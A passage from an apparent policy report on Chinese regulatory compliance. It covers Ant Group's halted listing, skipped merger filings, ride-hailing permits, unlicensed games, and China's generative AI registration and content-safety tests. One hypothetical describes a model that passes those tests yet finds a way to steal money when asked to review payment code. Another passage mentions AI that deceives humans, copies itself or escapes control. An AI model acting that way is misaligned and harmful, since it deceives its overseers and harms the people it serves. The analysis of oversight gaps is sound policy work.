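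Penalties stayed small for a while. In 2018 the central bank's Shanghai branch fined Alipay 4.12 million yuan, about $600,000, for breaking payment rules but did not specify which ones, according to Caixin Global's *Alipay Fined for Payment Rule Breach* (2018). A company of Alipay's size could treat that as a running cost. But regulators kept tightening the licensing rules. In August 2020 the securities regulator again revised the rules on fund sales, which it had been loosening in 2013, to strengthen the licensing requirement and define what unlicensed internet platforms could do for fund sellers. On November 1, 2020, new central bank rules took effect for financial holding companies, groups that own several kinds of financial business.

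### The listing that had its approvals

In August 2020, Ant applied to list simultaneously in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The Shanghai exchange's listing committee approved the application in September, and the Hong Kong exchange and the securities regulator did so in October. Ant planned to raise about $34.4 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing, at a valuation of about $313 billion. Trading was to start on November 5.

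The halt came thirteen days after the securities regulator's final consent.

- **October 21.** The securities regulator cleared the Shanghai share sale.
- **October 24.** Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant's controlling shareholder, told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that international banking rules suited old economies with old problems. Senior financial officials were in the audience.
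- **November 2.** The central bank, the banking regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange regulator summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives to a joint interview. The same day, the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules on online lending.
- **November 3.** The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. It cited the interview and the changing regulatory environment, and said that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. Ant then froze the Hong Kong half.

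None of the five meanings of "without notice" fits this case. Ant had not skipped a filing for the listing, kept its plans quiet or defied a request to wait. It had also disclosed the business that worried officials. Its prospectus showed that it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and that only around 2 percent of its total lending was on its own books. Banks supplied most of the rest, so they would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The draft rules of November 2 would require an online lender to fund at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant would then have needed far more capital than investors had assumed when they priced its shares.

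The Wall Street Journal reported that November, citing Chinese officials, that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing after Ma's remarks infuriated the leadership. The timing supports this, because the securities regulator had given its consent three days before the speech. But the new lending rules were probably already being prepared. Officials are unlikely to have written such detailed rules in the nine days after the speech, and the banking regulator had already tightened the rules for small lenders in September. If so, the speech probably affected when the new rules were applied to Ant. Without it, the company might have listed in November and its share price might have fallen when the rules came out.

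On either reading, a firm takes a risk by relying on its approvals. The securities regulator had judged Ant's disclosures to investors, while the central bank and the banking regulator were worried about loans and were not bound by the securities regulator's consent. Once the leadership's view changed, the securities regulator itself joined the interview, less than two weeks after giving that consent. An AI developer that had registered an export with MOFCOM could face the same problem if the CAC, or someone above both agencies, became alarmed about the model.

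### The restructuring and the fine

Ant returned the investors' money and spent more than two years restructuring. In April 2021, after another joint interview with regulators, it agreed to apply to become a financial holding company, which would put all its financial businesses under the central bank's supervision. It also had to loosen the links between Alipay and its loan products. Regulators told it to shrink Yu'e Bao, whose late paperwork they had excused eight years earlier. The market regulator had also begun to fine Alibaba for old mergers it had never filed. The legal scholar Angela Zhang sees this period as one of the swings from laxity to crackdown in Chinese regulation.

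In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6. On July 7 the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.123 billion yuan, a little under $1 billion, including confiscated income. They listed breaches in areas including corporate governance, consumer protection, payments, money-laundering controls and fund sales. As with Didi, the official grounds were years of conduct, not the attempt to list. The 2013 and 2014 episodes also involved payments and fund sales, but the authorities were not necessarily punishing those lapses.

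The fine was less than 3 percent of what Ant had hoped to raise, but the company lost more in value. The day after the fine, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation. Tighter lending rules would have caused part of this drop even if the listing had gone ahead.

Didi's managers had seen Ant's listing halted and its restructuring begin when they went ahead with their own listing in June 2021 rather than wait. Ant had completed every formal step, which gave officials a deadline for acting and an exchange that could carry out their decision. The people who had subscribed to Ant's shares got their money back. Didi raised its money before anyone stopped it, and its new shareholders then lost most of what they had invested.

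## Required filings and licences that firms skipped

Didi and Ant are unusual cases, but there are figures on how often Chinese firms skip routine filings for merger notifications, ride-hailing permits and game licences. In all three areas, firms ignored a legal requirement on a large scale for years. They rarely hid it, since they announced the mergers, sent their trip records to the government and sold the games in a public store. The figures therefore measure skipped filings and are only weak evidence of how often firms keep information from officials.

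### Unfiled mergers

The Anti-Monopoly Law of 2008 requires companies above a certain size to notify the authorities before one takes control of another. One of the original tests applied to deals in which the companies had combined sales in China of more than 2 billion yuan and at least two of them sold more than 400 million each. Officials have 30 days for a first review and another 90 for a full one, and the companies may not complete the deal in the meantime, so what the law calls a notification works as an approval.

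Large internet firms easily met the size threshold for filing mergers, but most did not file. Many used the same offshore arrangement as Didi, controlling their Chinese businesses through contracts instead of shares. The government had never settled whether this was legal. Officials were reluctant to accept filings from these firms because clearing a merger might have looked like an endorsement of the arrangement. This gave the firms an excuse not to file.

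They also risked little by not filing. The maximum fine was 500,000 yuan, about $78,000. For a firm buying a business for 1 billion yuan and expecting it to earn 4 percent a year, a fifteen-day wait would cost about 1.6 million yuan, three times the fine. Simple cases took roughly fifteen days on average in 2021, once officials had accepted the papers, according to 汉坤 (2022), a review by the law firm Han Kun. Officials unconditionally cleared about 678 of the 683 mergers they decided that year. Most of the firms that didn't file would probably have been cleared too, but for a buyer in a hurry, the delay would have cost more than the fine.

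The market regulator began fining firms for these old deals in December 2020, starting with Alibaba, the Tencent-backed publisher China Literature and the parcel-locker company Hive Box, according to Tech Newsday's *China Sanctions Tech Giants For Failing To Report Old Deals*. All three deals involved the offshore structure, according to *The coming wave of stringent enforcement actions in China* (2021), by the law firm Freshfields. Guidelines for internet platforms then confirmed that having such a structure does not exempt a firm from filing, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

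| Date of penalties | Unfiled deals | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3 | Alibaba, China Literature, Hive Box |
| March 12, 2021 | 10 | Tencent, Baidu, Didi, and companies controlled by Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and Meituan |
| Other decisions before November 20, 2021 | 31 | Internet platform companies |
| November 20, 2021 | 43 | Tencent (13 deals), Alibaba (12), Baidu, JD.com, Meituan, ByteDance |
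| July 10, 2022 | 28 | Tencent (12), Alibaba (5) |

The figure of 31 deals in the third row is the running total of 87 that Global Times gave in November 2021, minus the other batches it includes. With the July 2022 batch, the regulator had penalized at least 115 deals. Some were not internet deals. For example, Alibaba's department store subsidiary bought a chain of stores in Xi'an in 2018, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust enforcer imposes record fines on tech giants*.

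The Financial Express' *China fines tech giants including Alibaba* (2021) reported that the November batch included deals from as far back as 2012. It also included Alibaba's purchase of the mapping company AutoNavi, which had traded on an American exchange, so officials could have learned of the deal from press coverage. Investors mostly ignored the penalties, according to Caixin's *Markets Unfazed by Slate of Petty Antitrust Fines for China’s Internet Giants* (2021). One maximum fine for each of the 115 deals would have totalled about 58 million yuan, less than 1 percent of what the CAC later fined Didi.

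An amendment to the law took effect on August 1, 2022. A firm that skips the filing now faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan if the merger does not harm competition. If it does or may harm competition, the limit is 10 percent of the firm's sales in the previous year, which would be more than 17 billion yuan for a company with Didi's 2021 revenue. In especially serious cases, the regulator can multiply the fine by two to five. Cheng (2022), in *Antitrust cases resolved ahead of law enforcement*, noted that the last large batch of old cases came three weeks before the change. Bloomberg's *China Watchdog Fined Alibaba, Tencent Over Reporting Past Deals* (2022) shows that Tencent and Alibaba still paid the old fine of 500,000 yuan a deal.

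For the hypothetical buyer, a 5 million yuan fine makes waiting the cheaper choice once the chance of being caught exceeds about one in three. But filing had already picked up before the fines rose. By Han Kun's count, regulators decided 44 percent more mergers in 2021 than in 2020, although the maximum fine in 2021 was still 500,000 yuan. The publicity and the wider campaign against internet companies may have frightened firms more than the size of the fine did. Some of the increase could also be deals that the pandemic had delayed.

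China's market regulator (市场监管总局) has since published a guide to penalties for mergers completed unlawfully after August 2022. It may let off a first-time offender if the merger was harmless, the firm reports itself before anyone finds out, and the firm restores the situation before the merger. In one example, two companies dissolve a joint venture they had failed to report. A developer that had already published a model's weights could not undo its breach in this way.

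The share of internet deals that firms failed to file cannot be calculated from published figures, because nobody has published the number of deals by internet firms that met the size test. The 84 internet deals penalized in 2021 equal 11 percent of all the mergers that reached officials that year, filed or not. That percentage is not a rate of non-filing, since the penalties cover a decade of deals in one sector and the filings cover one year in every sector. Among firms with offshore structures, nearly all such deals may have gone unfiled before 2020. After 2022, a small number of penalties could mean that firms now comply, or that detection is as slow as it was for the deal from 2012.

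### Ride-hailing permits

The transport ministry's figures are much better because they include a denominator. Under national rules from 2016, a ride-hailing trip is legal only if the platform company has a permit to operate, the car has one for commercial passenger use, and the driver has one too. Each month the ministry publishes the share of a platform's orders in which both the car and the driver had permits. A platform can hold its own permit and still send passengers mostly to cars and drivers that lack permits.

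Didi operated for years without all the permits required for its cars and drivers. In June 2021, the month it listed in New York, 39.5 percent of its orders were served by a car and driver that both had permits, according to Global Times' *China’s online ride-hailing industry records a 12.4% drop in orders in June* (2021). Ruqi, a smaller competitor that belongs to a state-owned carmaker in Guangzhou, reached 93.4 percent. Didi had about 90 percent of the market, so the national rate must have been between 36 and 46 percent, whatever the other platforms' rates were. Platforms reported 701 million orders that month. On these figures, roughly 400 million of them lacked a permit for the car, the driver or both.

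| Platform | Orders meeting the permit rule, mid-2021 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruqi | 93.4% (June) | 1st of the ten largest platforms |
| Didi | 39.5% (June) | 9th of ten |
| Meituan | 30.4% (July) | Last of seven services that pass orders to other platforms |
| Huaxiaozhu, Didi's budget app | 23.6% (July) | 10th of ten |

None of the seventeen largest platforms complied fully. The July figure for Meituan comes from South China Morning Post's *Didi’s ride-hailing dominance grows in China despite cybersecurity crackdown from Beijing*, and the one for Huaxiaozhu comes from Lu (2021), *Didi’s Shares Dive as China Steps Up Oversight of Ride-Hailers*.

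In September 2021, five ministries summoned Didi and ten other platforms and gave them until the end of the year to meet the requirements. At the time, 43 percent of Didi's trips complied with the permit rule, according to Caixin's *Transportation Ministry to Intensify Pressure on Ride-Hailing Industry* (2022). The deadline had little effect on the worst performer, Didi's budget app Huaxiaozhu. In January 2022, during the CAC's review of Didi, 31.6 percent of Huaxiaozhu's trips complied, according to Pandaily's *Chinese Online Ride-Hailing Orders See Annual Decrease of 25 Million*.

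Compliance improved slowly after that, partly because cities issued many more permits. In June 2021, China had licensed 3.49 million drivers and 1.33 million cars for ride-hailing, while Didi alone counted 13 million drivers. By October 2023, the totals had risen to 6.33 million licensed drivers and 2.71 million licensed cars, according to Xinhua's *China's online car-hailing orders rise in October* (2023).

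The newest ranking is for September 2026, when 402 platforms held permits and received 981 million orders (王, 2026, *网约车监管信息交互系统9月份共收到订单信息9.81亿单*). In 26 of 36 major cities, at least 80 percent of orders met the rule. Shenzhen had the highest rate and Beijing the lowest, and Shanghai was also below 80 percent. Beijing and Shanghai license only drivers who are officially registered as local residents, which excludes most migrants who want to drive there. Didi and Huaxiaozhu held the last two places, as they had in July (中新经纬, 2026, *截至7月底全国402家网约车平台公司取得经营许可*). Their rank doesn't show how far they still fall short, since a platform could be last of ten with a fairly high rate.

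Officials can easily find violations because platforms must upload their trip data. In Hangzhou, according to Zhejiang's transport department, officials search the data for trips by cars or drivers without permits, then send inspectors to collect evidence on the street. They inspect platforms with poor rates every month, publish the names of repeat offenders and can, in the worst cases, close a platform or revoke its permit. Hangzhou had the third-highest rate in the country in September 2026.

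The method depends on platforms reporting their own trips honestly. In July 2021, transport officials in Xi'an called Didi's data "fraudulent" and complained that missing records left them with a large blind spot, according to the South China Morning Post. Five years later, Xi'an was among the four worst cities in the ranking. The Xi'an case is the closest that the three sets of figures come to concealment from a regulator. It concerned records that Didi had to hand over routinely, and a developer would report on its own model in the same way.

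Fines have stayed modest. In August 2026, Shanghai fined twelve platforms a combined 25 million yuan or slightly more, about 2 million each, according to MLex's *China's Shanghai ride-hailing platforms tighten compliance after $3.7m fines* (2026). Seventeen platforms then promised to check drivers and cars more carefully. Under a 2022 notice from eight departments, officials can also suspend a platform or have its app removed from stores. But Caixin's *China to Strengthen Oversight of Ride-Hailing Industry* (2022) reports that this applies to serious violations, such as endangering data security, when the company refuses to correct them. Closing Didi over permits would strand passengers and put millions of drivers out of work.

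This rate is based on all orders that platforms report to the national system, so it leaves out unreported trips and platforms that operate without any permit. It also counts trips rather than firms. In 2021 every large platform broke the rule on some trips, so the violation rate among large platforms would be 100 percent if counted by firm.

### Games without a licence

China treats electronic games as publications, and a publisher needs a licence number from the press regulator, which reviews the content. According to SoyaCincau, this has applied since 2016 to every mobile game that charges players or sells them anything, while free games with nothing for sale are exempt. The publisher must have the number before the game goes into an app store. In the terms used for AI models, this is an approval, and the app store, a private company, can also ask to see the number before offering the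 game to the public.

For about four years, Apple mostly did not ask developers for the licences that China required for games. Chinese Android app stores had long enforced the rule, as NDTV reported, but Apple's Chinese store carried tens of thousands of unlicensed games. According to *Apple's Biggest Removal Ever Takes 39,000 Mobile Games Off App Store* (Strawhun, 2021), the press regulator then announced that it would tighten its supervision from 2020, and in February Apple told developers to provide their licence numbers.

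Apple first gave unlicensed games until June 30. In July it stopped them from receiving updates, and over the summer it removed the first large group. Kuhns (2020), in *Apple removes nearly 39,000 unlicensed iOS games from China App Store*, reported that more than 26,000 games were removed on July 1, while AppleMagazine's *Apple removes thousands of apps from Chinese App Store* counted 30,000 in August. The rest had until the end of the year. On December 31, Apple removed about 39,000 games, its largest removal in a single day. MacRumors' *Apple Removes 39,000 Games From China App Store* (2020) reported that only 74 of the 1,500 most popular paid games in the Chinese store were left. iMore's *Apple removed nearly 100,000 games from App Store in China in 2020* (2020) reported estimates for the whole year ranging from nearly 100,000 games to 140,000.

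All 1,500 paid games needed a licence, so they make a good denominator. If Apple removed the missing games because they had no licence, about 95 percent had been on sale illegally. That is the highest rate of violation in the three areas, but the hardest to apply to Chinese technology firms. Many of the games came from foreign publishers, such as the French company Ubisoft, which lost an Assassin's Creed title. Big Chinese publishers usually wanted their games in the Android stores too, where they could not do without a licence, so the violators were probably mostly foreign publishers and small developers. The count does not separate them by nationality or size. It also leaves out developers who stayed legal by making their games free, and those who gave up on China before Apple started checking.

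Most of the publishers could not have complied. The press regulator stopped issuing licences for about nine months in 2018, and in 2020 it approved only around 1,400 games. At that pace, it would have needed almost 28 years to license the games that Apple removed on 31 December 2020.

### Why firms complied, or didn't

| | Penalty | How officials could find out | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
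| Mergers | 500,000 yuan at most until August 2022, far more since | Companies usually announced large deals, but officials took up to nine years to act | Nobody outside government |
| Ride-hailing | Local fines, about 2 million yuan per platform in Shanghai in 2026 | Platforms upload the data on each trip | The platform can refuse a driver, and app stores can remove the platform |
| Games | Removal from the store and loss of all sales there | The store can ask for the licence number | The app store |

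Easy detection alone did little to stop violations. The transport ministry published how many of Didi's trips broke the rule each month, yet the company kept breaking it for years. Officials could have found the mergers in the business press. In both areas, firms seem to have judged, correctly for a long time, that officials who knew about a violation would do little about it.

The app store made the biggest difference, but only once Apple had a reason to enforce the rule. Until 2020 Apple could have checked for licences, but it earned a commission on sales by games that had none. Similarly, Didi could have turned away drivers without permits but would have lost trips to competitors. Companies in this position enforce licensing rules only as strictly as the state makes them. When the state pressed Apple, unlicensed games disappeared within a year, whereas ride-hailing platforms were still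 paying fines for unlicensed drivers five years after the ministries had summoned them.

An AI developer has more reason to comply when it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, because the app has to go through app stores that have long asked for licence numbers, and officials can order its removal. No Chinese intermediary makes such a check when a developer uploads model weights to a foreign hosting site. That developer is in roughly the same position as an internet company closing a merger in 2015, which could go ahead and deal with the regulator later.

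The comparison with mergers may still exaggerate the risk, because the paperwork in all three areas was unusually hard to complete. Officials hesitated to accept merger filings from firms with offshore structures, Beijing would not license most would-be drivers, and the press regulator approved only a small fraction of the games on sale. Many violators had to choose between breaking the rule and leaving the market. A laboratory that can register a model in a few days has much less reason to skip the filing. It would have more reason to do so if officials began using registration to hold models back.

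The violations were also routine and individually harmless. An official could forgive one unlicensed driver, or fine Tencent 500,000 yuan for an old acquisition, without anyone asking why the state had allowed the violation. A laboratory whose unregistered model could break into a bank should expect a response closer to the central bank's halt of Alipay's virtual cards. The rates from these three areas are therefore a better guide to how Chinese firms would handle the paperwork for an ordinary model than for their most dangerous one.

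## Public chatbots and the registration system since 2023

A developer must register a chatbot before opening it to the Chinese public, and the leading laboratories appear to have done so. Officials have found many unregistered services, but the operators they have named were small. Large developers therefore have a much better record of registering chatbots than large internet firms had of reporting mergers or obtaining ride-hailing permits. Registration is a weaker safeguard against undisclosed abilities, because the required tests mostly cover political and other unlawful content.

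### Who has to register

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A programming interface counts as a service, so the rules also apply to a company that sells access to its model without running a chatbot.

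Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can train a model, test it for a year and use it in its own offices without registering anything. It also does not have to register if it serves only customers abroad.

The duty to register comes from Article 17, which requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The phrase comes from older internet rules and easily covers a chatbot with millions of users. The stricter April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required a security assessment before any generative AI product served the public, whatever its influence on opinion.

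The draft would also have required all training data to comply with Chinese censorship rules. That would have delayed developers by months, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The final version applies the censorship rules only to model output that the general public can see. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the newspaper that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

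In practice, a chatbot needs two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. Once the service completes the process, called beian, the CAC adds it to the national list. An app that only calls a model someone else has registered goes through a simpler process, dengji, which involves only the provincial office. Either way, the app must display the model's name and registration number.

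The provincial office matters because developers deal with it directly. Beijing's office handles the most models, about 30 percent of the national total according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the city said it had cut the average filing time to two months by advising companies individually. So a new Beijing company with a finished chatbot can expect to spend weeks in contact with officials before launching it.

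### Ernie Bot's wait

The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on March 16, 2023, before the rules existed, and gave access only to invited users and selected business customers. The draft rules came out in April and the final rules in July. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, sixteen days after the final rules took effect.

Zhipu (the Beijing laboratory also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, Baichuan and SenseTime opened their chatbots to the public at about the same time as Baidu, and ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also obtained clearance that week.

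Baidu's use of invitations is weak evidence that it was deferring to regulators, because Google put Bard behind a waiting list in the same month and didn't need Chinese approval. New chatbots were expensive to run and made embarrassing mistakes, so companies had other reasons to limit access. The August releases are stronger evidence. A group of companies with different products and different amounts of computing power opened their chatbots in the same week, and it is unlikely that they all became ready at once. They opened together because officials cleared them together, so the wait for clearance had been holding them back.

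Officials could read about Ernie Bot in the press, and presumably try it, for more than five months before it opened to everyone. Although Chinese companies were anxious about falling behind ChatGPT during this period, none of the large ones is known to have opened a chatbot to the public early.

Another laboratory may have been waiting a few months later. Yu's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early 2024 article for ChinaTalk, compared the Chinese versions of several models with those on Hugging Face, an American hosting site that China blocks. The Chinese interface for one model, Yi, was not yet widely available, though Yu does not explain why. The model was already on Hugging Face, where it seemed entirely uncensored.

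### How many services have registered

The CAC had approved about 40 models and applications when Yu wrote. The totals have since grown quickly.

| Date | Services registered nationally (beian) | Apps registered locally (dengji) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The newest figures come from a notice the Cyberspace Administration of China published on November 20, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The end-of-2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the November 2025 row comes from *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird.

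Among the leading developers, Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax obtained clearance in the first week. Alibaba and Tencent followed in September 2023 and Moonshot in November. Yu treated DeepSeek's website as approved by the CAC in early 2024.

The CAC's conduct suggests that the major developers' chatbots are registered. In 2026 it ran a campaign against abuses of AI, and the first abuse on its list was failing to register a model. The agency's summary of the first phase, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), credits Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek with improving their controls. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), on the second phase, gives the same credit to the chatbots of ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The CAC is unlikely to have praised unregistered chatbots during a campaign against them.

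The eight large developers have no known violations, but a sample this small is statistically compatible with a true violation rate as high as 31 percent. The eight cases are also not independent, since the developers watched one another and dealt with the same agency. Someone would probably have noticed a violation, though, because anyone can look for a registration number in a popular app.

### The services that did not register

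Enforcement began slowly, mostly with orders to correct violations. Under Article 21 of the Measures, officials apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty for a violation, officials first warn the provider or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

One early target was the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio in Chongqing, which ran more than ten websites. Tech Edition reported that the studio had offered access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment. The local CAC office summoned its representatives and ordered them to end that access. The studio had not built a model of its own, and it would have had little chance of registering ChatGPT, which belongs to an American company.

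In April 2025 the CAC began its first national campaign against the misuse of AI, which targeted unregistered services among other things. Shanghai officials had about 2,700 AI agents taken down by June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). That figure includes agents removed for other violations, such as cloning people's voices and digitally undressing them. Shanghai's regulators also found that several generative AI platforms had skipped their mandatory security assessments and then produced pornographic and violent content. Some of these companies had to suspend their services pending review, according to Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

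By November 2025, Shanghai had got local app stores to remove 54 apps that used generative AI in violation of the rules. Officials also rechecked 26 websites they had earlier told to remove functions, to make sure the problems had not returned. They penalized three websites that had refused to make changes. Bird & Bird describe these as the city's first penalties under the Interim Measures, which had taken effect more than two years earlier. Five other sites avoided penalties because they were first-time violators. Some had skipped the security assessment, and others had offered to ghostwrite academic papers. Officials told them to remove the functions and advised them on how to register.

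The 2026 campaign was larger. In its first phase, from April to early July, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, several times the number of services and apps that had ever registered. But that total covers every kind of violation, from missing registrations to weak content filters, so it can't be used to work out what share of products were unregistered.

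The companies that sources identify as having skipped the assessment or registration are all small. The three websites penalized in Shanghai are not named, but a large developer would probably not have refused an order over a single site. Large companies do break other AI rules. In April 2026 the CAC penalized those responsible for three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng, for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). The regulator cited the Interim Measures among other rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). The agency was therefore willing to use these rules publicly against one of the country's biggest technology companies, and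 it could easily have added a charge if Maoxiang had been unregistered.

A plausible explanation for the difference in size is that a tiny website can use another company's model, collect subscriptions for a few months and close, while a large developer can't hide its chatbot and has far more to lose from a suspension. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

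App stores add a second check, as they did with games. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei's app store began a special review of whether generative AI apps had registered.

### New versions of a registered model

A company registers a service once but may replace the model behind it several times a year. The Interim Measures require the company to update its algorithm filing when details change, following the procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which allow ten working days after a change to report it. The Measures do not require a company to register each new version separately or to wait for an official response before switching models.

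The technical requirements also leave much of this to the developer. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, tells companies to repeat the safety assessment themselves after an important update. The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists retesting after an update as one example of what a company may do.

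New versions seem to rarely lead to a formal change in registration. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new services and one changed registration. Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or about 25 every two months, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Moonshot released another, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Many of the 857 never powered a Chinese chatbot, and a company may register an important new model as a new service. Even so, the CAC should have recorded more than one change if every upgrade of a public chatbot required one.

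Companies update their registrations for some changes. Apple extended the registration of its Apple Intelligence service to cover iPads and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Officials can understand a change in supported devices without testing the model.

DeepSeek is the best-known case. In January 2025 it offered its R1 model through its chatbot and published the weights, drawing worldwide attention. About a year earlier, Yu had compared DeepSeek's "CAC-approved" Chinese service with its Hugging Face model. The chatbot was therefore probably registered well before R1, although Yu gives no registration number or date. If so, DeepSeek was adding a stronger model to a service that was already lawful. It may have told officials about R1 in advance, but the chatbot's registration doesn't show that it did.

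This makes the leading laboratories' clean record weaker evidence that they would tell regulators before releasing a major model. Their registrations show only that officials knew of each company's chatbot before it first opened to the public. When a company releases a major model in late 2026, its filing may date from 2023 and describe a system that could barely write a working program.

### What the tests measure

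To register, a company has to show how its model answers test questions, using a method TC260 set out in 2024. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that won't discuss China at all.

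The 31 risks fall into five groups.

- Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, religion, sex or age.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
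- Two concern answers that are too inaccurate or unreliable for specialized uses such as medicine.

The 2025 standard, in force since November of that year, keeps the number of risks at 31. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. The threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a developer can't reach it just by adding a keyword filter. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax all helped to draft the standard, so those developers know the test well. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University, were unsure how far officials could enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and rapid releases.

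Developers prepare for the tests by training models to give politically acceptable answers. Yu found in DeepSeek's technical report that the company had twenty people writing test cases for different kinds of unsafe content. On DeepSeek's own website, the model gave short answers that followed the official line, and it refused to write an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China.

These tests do not measure whether a model can break into a computer network, so a model with a perfect score could be as dangerous as one that failed. For example, a model might refuse every politically sensitive question and answer the rest lawfully, yet find a way to steal money when a user asks it to review the code of a payment system. The request looks like ordinary programming work, and the answer contains nothing obscene, discriminatory or subversive.

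The pass mark is also unsuitable for catching rare but catastrophic answers. A model could give unacceptable answers to 200 of 2,000 questions and still meet the 90 percent mark. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or historically inaccurate, but the model should fail if even one gives a workable method for making a dangerous virus.

The people who wrote the rules knew about these dangers. In the 2024 document, they told companies to pay attention to the risk that people will use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, and to be careful with systems that might deceive humans or copy themselves. But they attached no questions or pass mark to this warning, and the 2025 standard leaves out the general section that contained it.

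Officials could still ask about a model's abilities under Article 19 of the Measures, which requires a company to cooperate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithms, and provide technical help. An inspector who suspected that a model was good at hacking could use Article 19 to demand a demonstration. But the ordinary test results wouldn't give the inspector a reason to suspect this.

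Outsiders can learn little from public disclosures. Of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted, only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813. Companies may have run tests privately or shared results with officials, so these figures don't show how much the CAC knows.

### What Zhipu told its investors

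When the AI developer Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, its prospectus warned of the substantial burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, The Star reported. The rules required it, among other things, to act as a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. Zhipu said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it in compliance, and that a failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

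Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from lawsuits, so they tend to list every danger they can think of. But Zhipu, which registered its chatbot in the first group in 2023, still described compliance as uncertain more than two years later. Its duties continue after registration because a chatbot can say something unlawful at any time. That gives Zhipu a strong reason to stay on good terms with the CAC, and perhaps to tell it informally about a major release even when no filing is due.

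The same incentive leads the company to put most of its effort into content. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newspaper that Chinese rules focus more on controlling information and protecting data. California, by contrast, requires developers to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes many deaths. A compliance department in Beijing that follows its legal checklist may therefore never ask the engineers whether the model can hack computer systems.

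### Changes in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, includes the law's first article on AI. The article provides for state support for research and stronger monitoring and assessment of risks. It leaves the details to later rules and sets no test that a developer must pass before releasing a model. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan. Chatbot providers now risk larger fines because the Interim Measures rely on this law for many of their penalties. A company of Alibaba's size would still lose far more money if its chatbot were suspended.

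New rules on chatbots that imitate human companions followed in April and took effect in July. They require providers to manage security throughout a service's life, including when they upgrade it, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The upgrade requirement comes closer to regulating new versions, but the rules mainly address users' emotional dependence on chatbots. A general-purpose model that writes code for programmers would mostly fall outside these rules.

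Officials have also been paying more attention to dangerous abilities. The CAC's July summary praised MiniMax for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. Such blocking protects only the service that MiniMax runs itself. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers had warned about. The same month, TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which recommends measures against different kinds of risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

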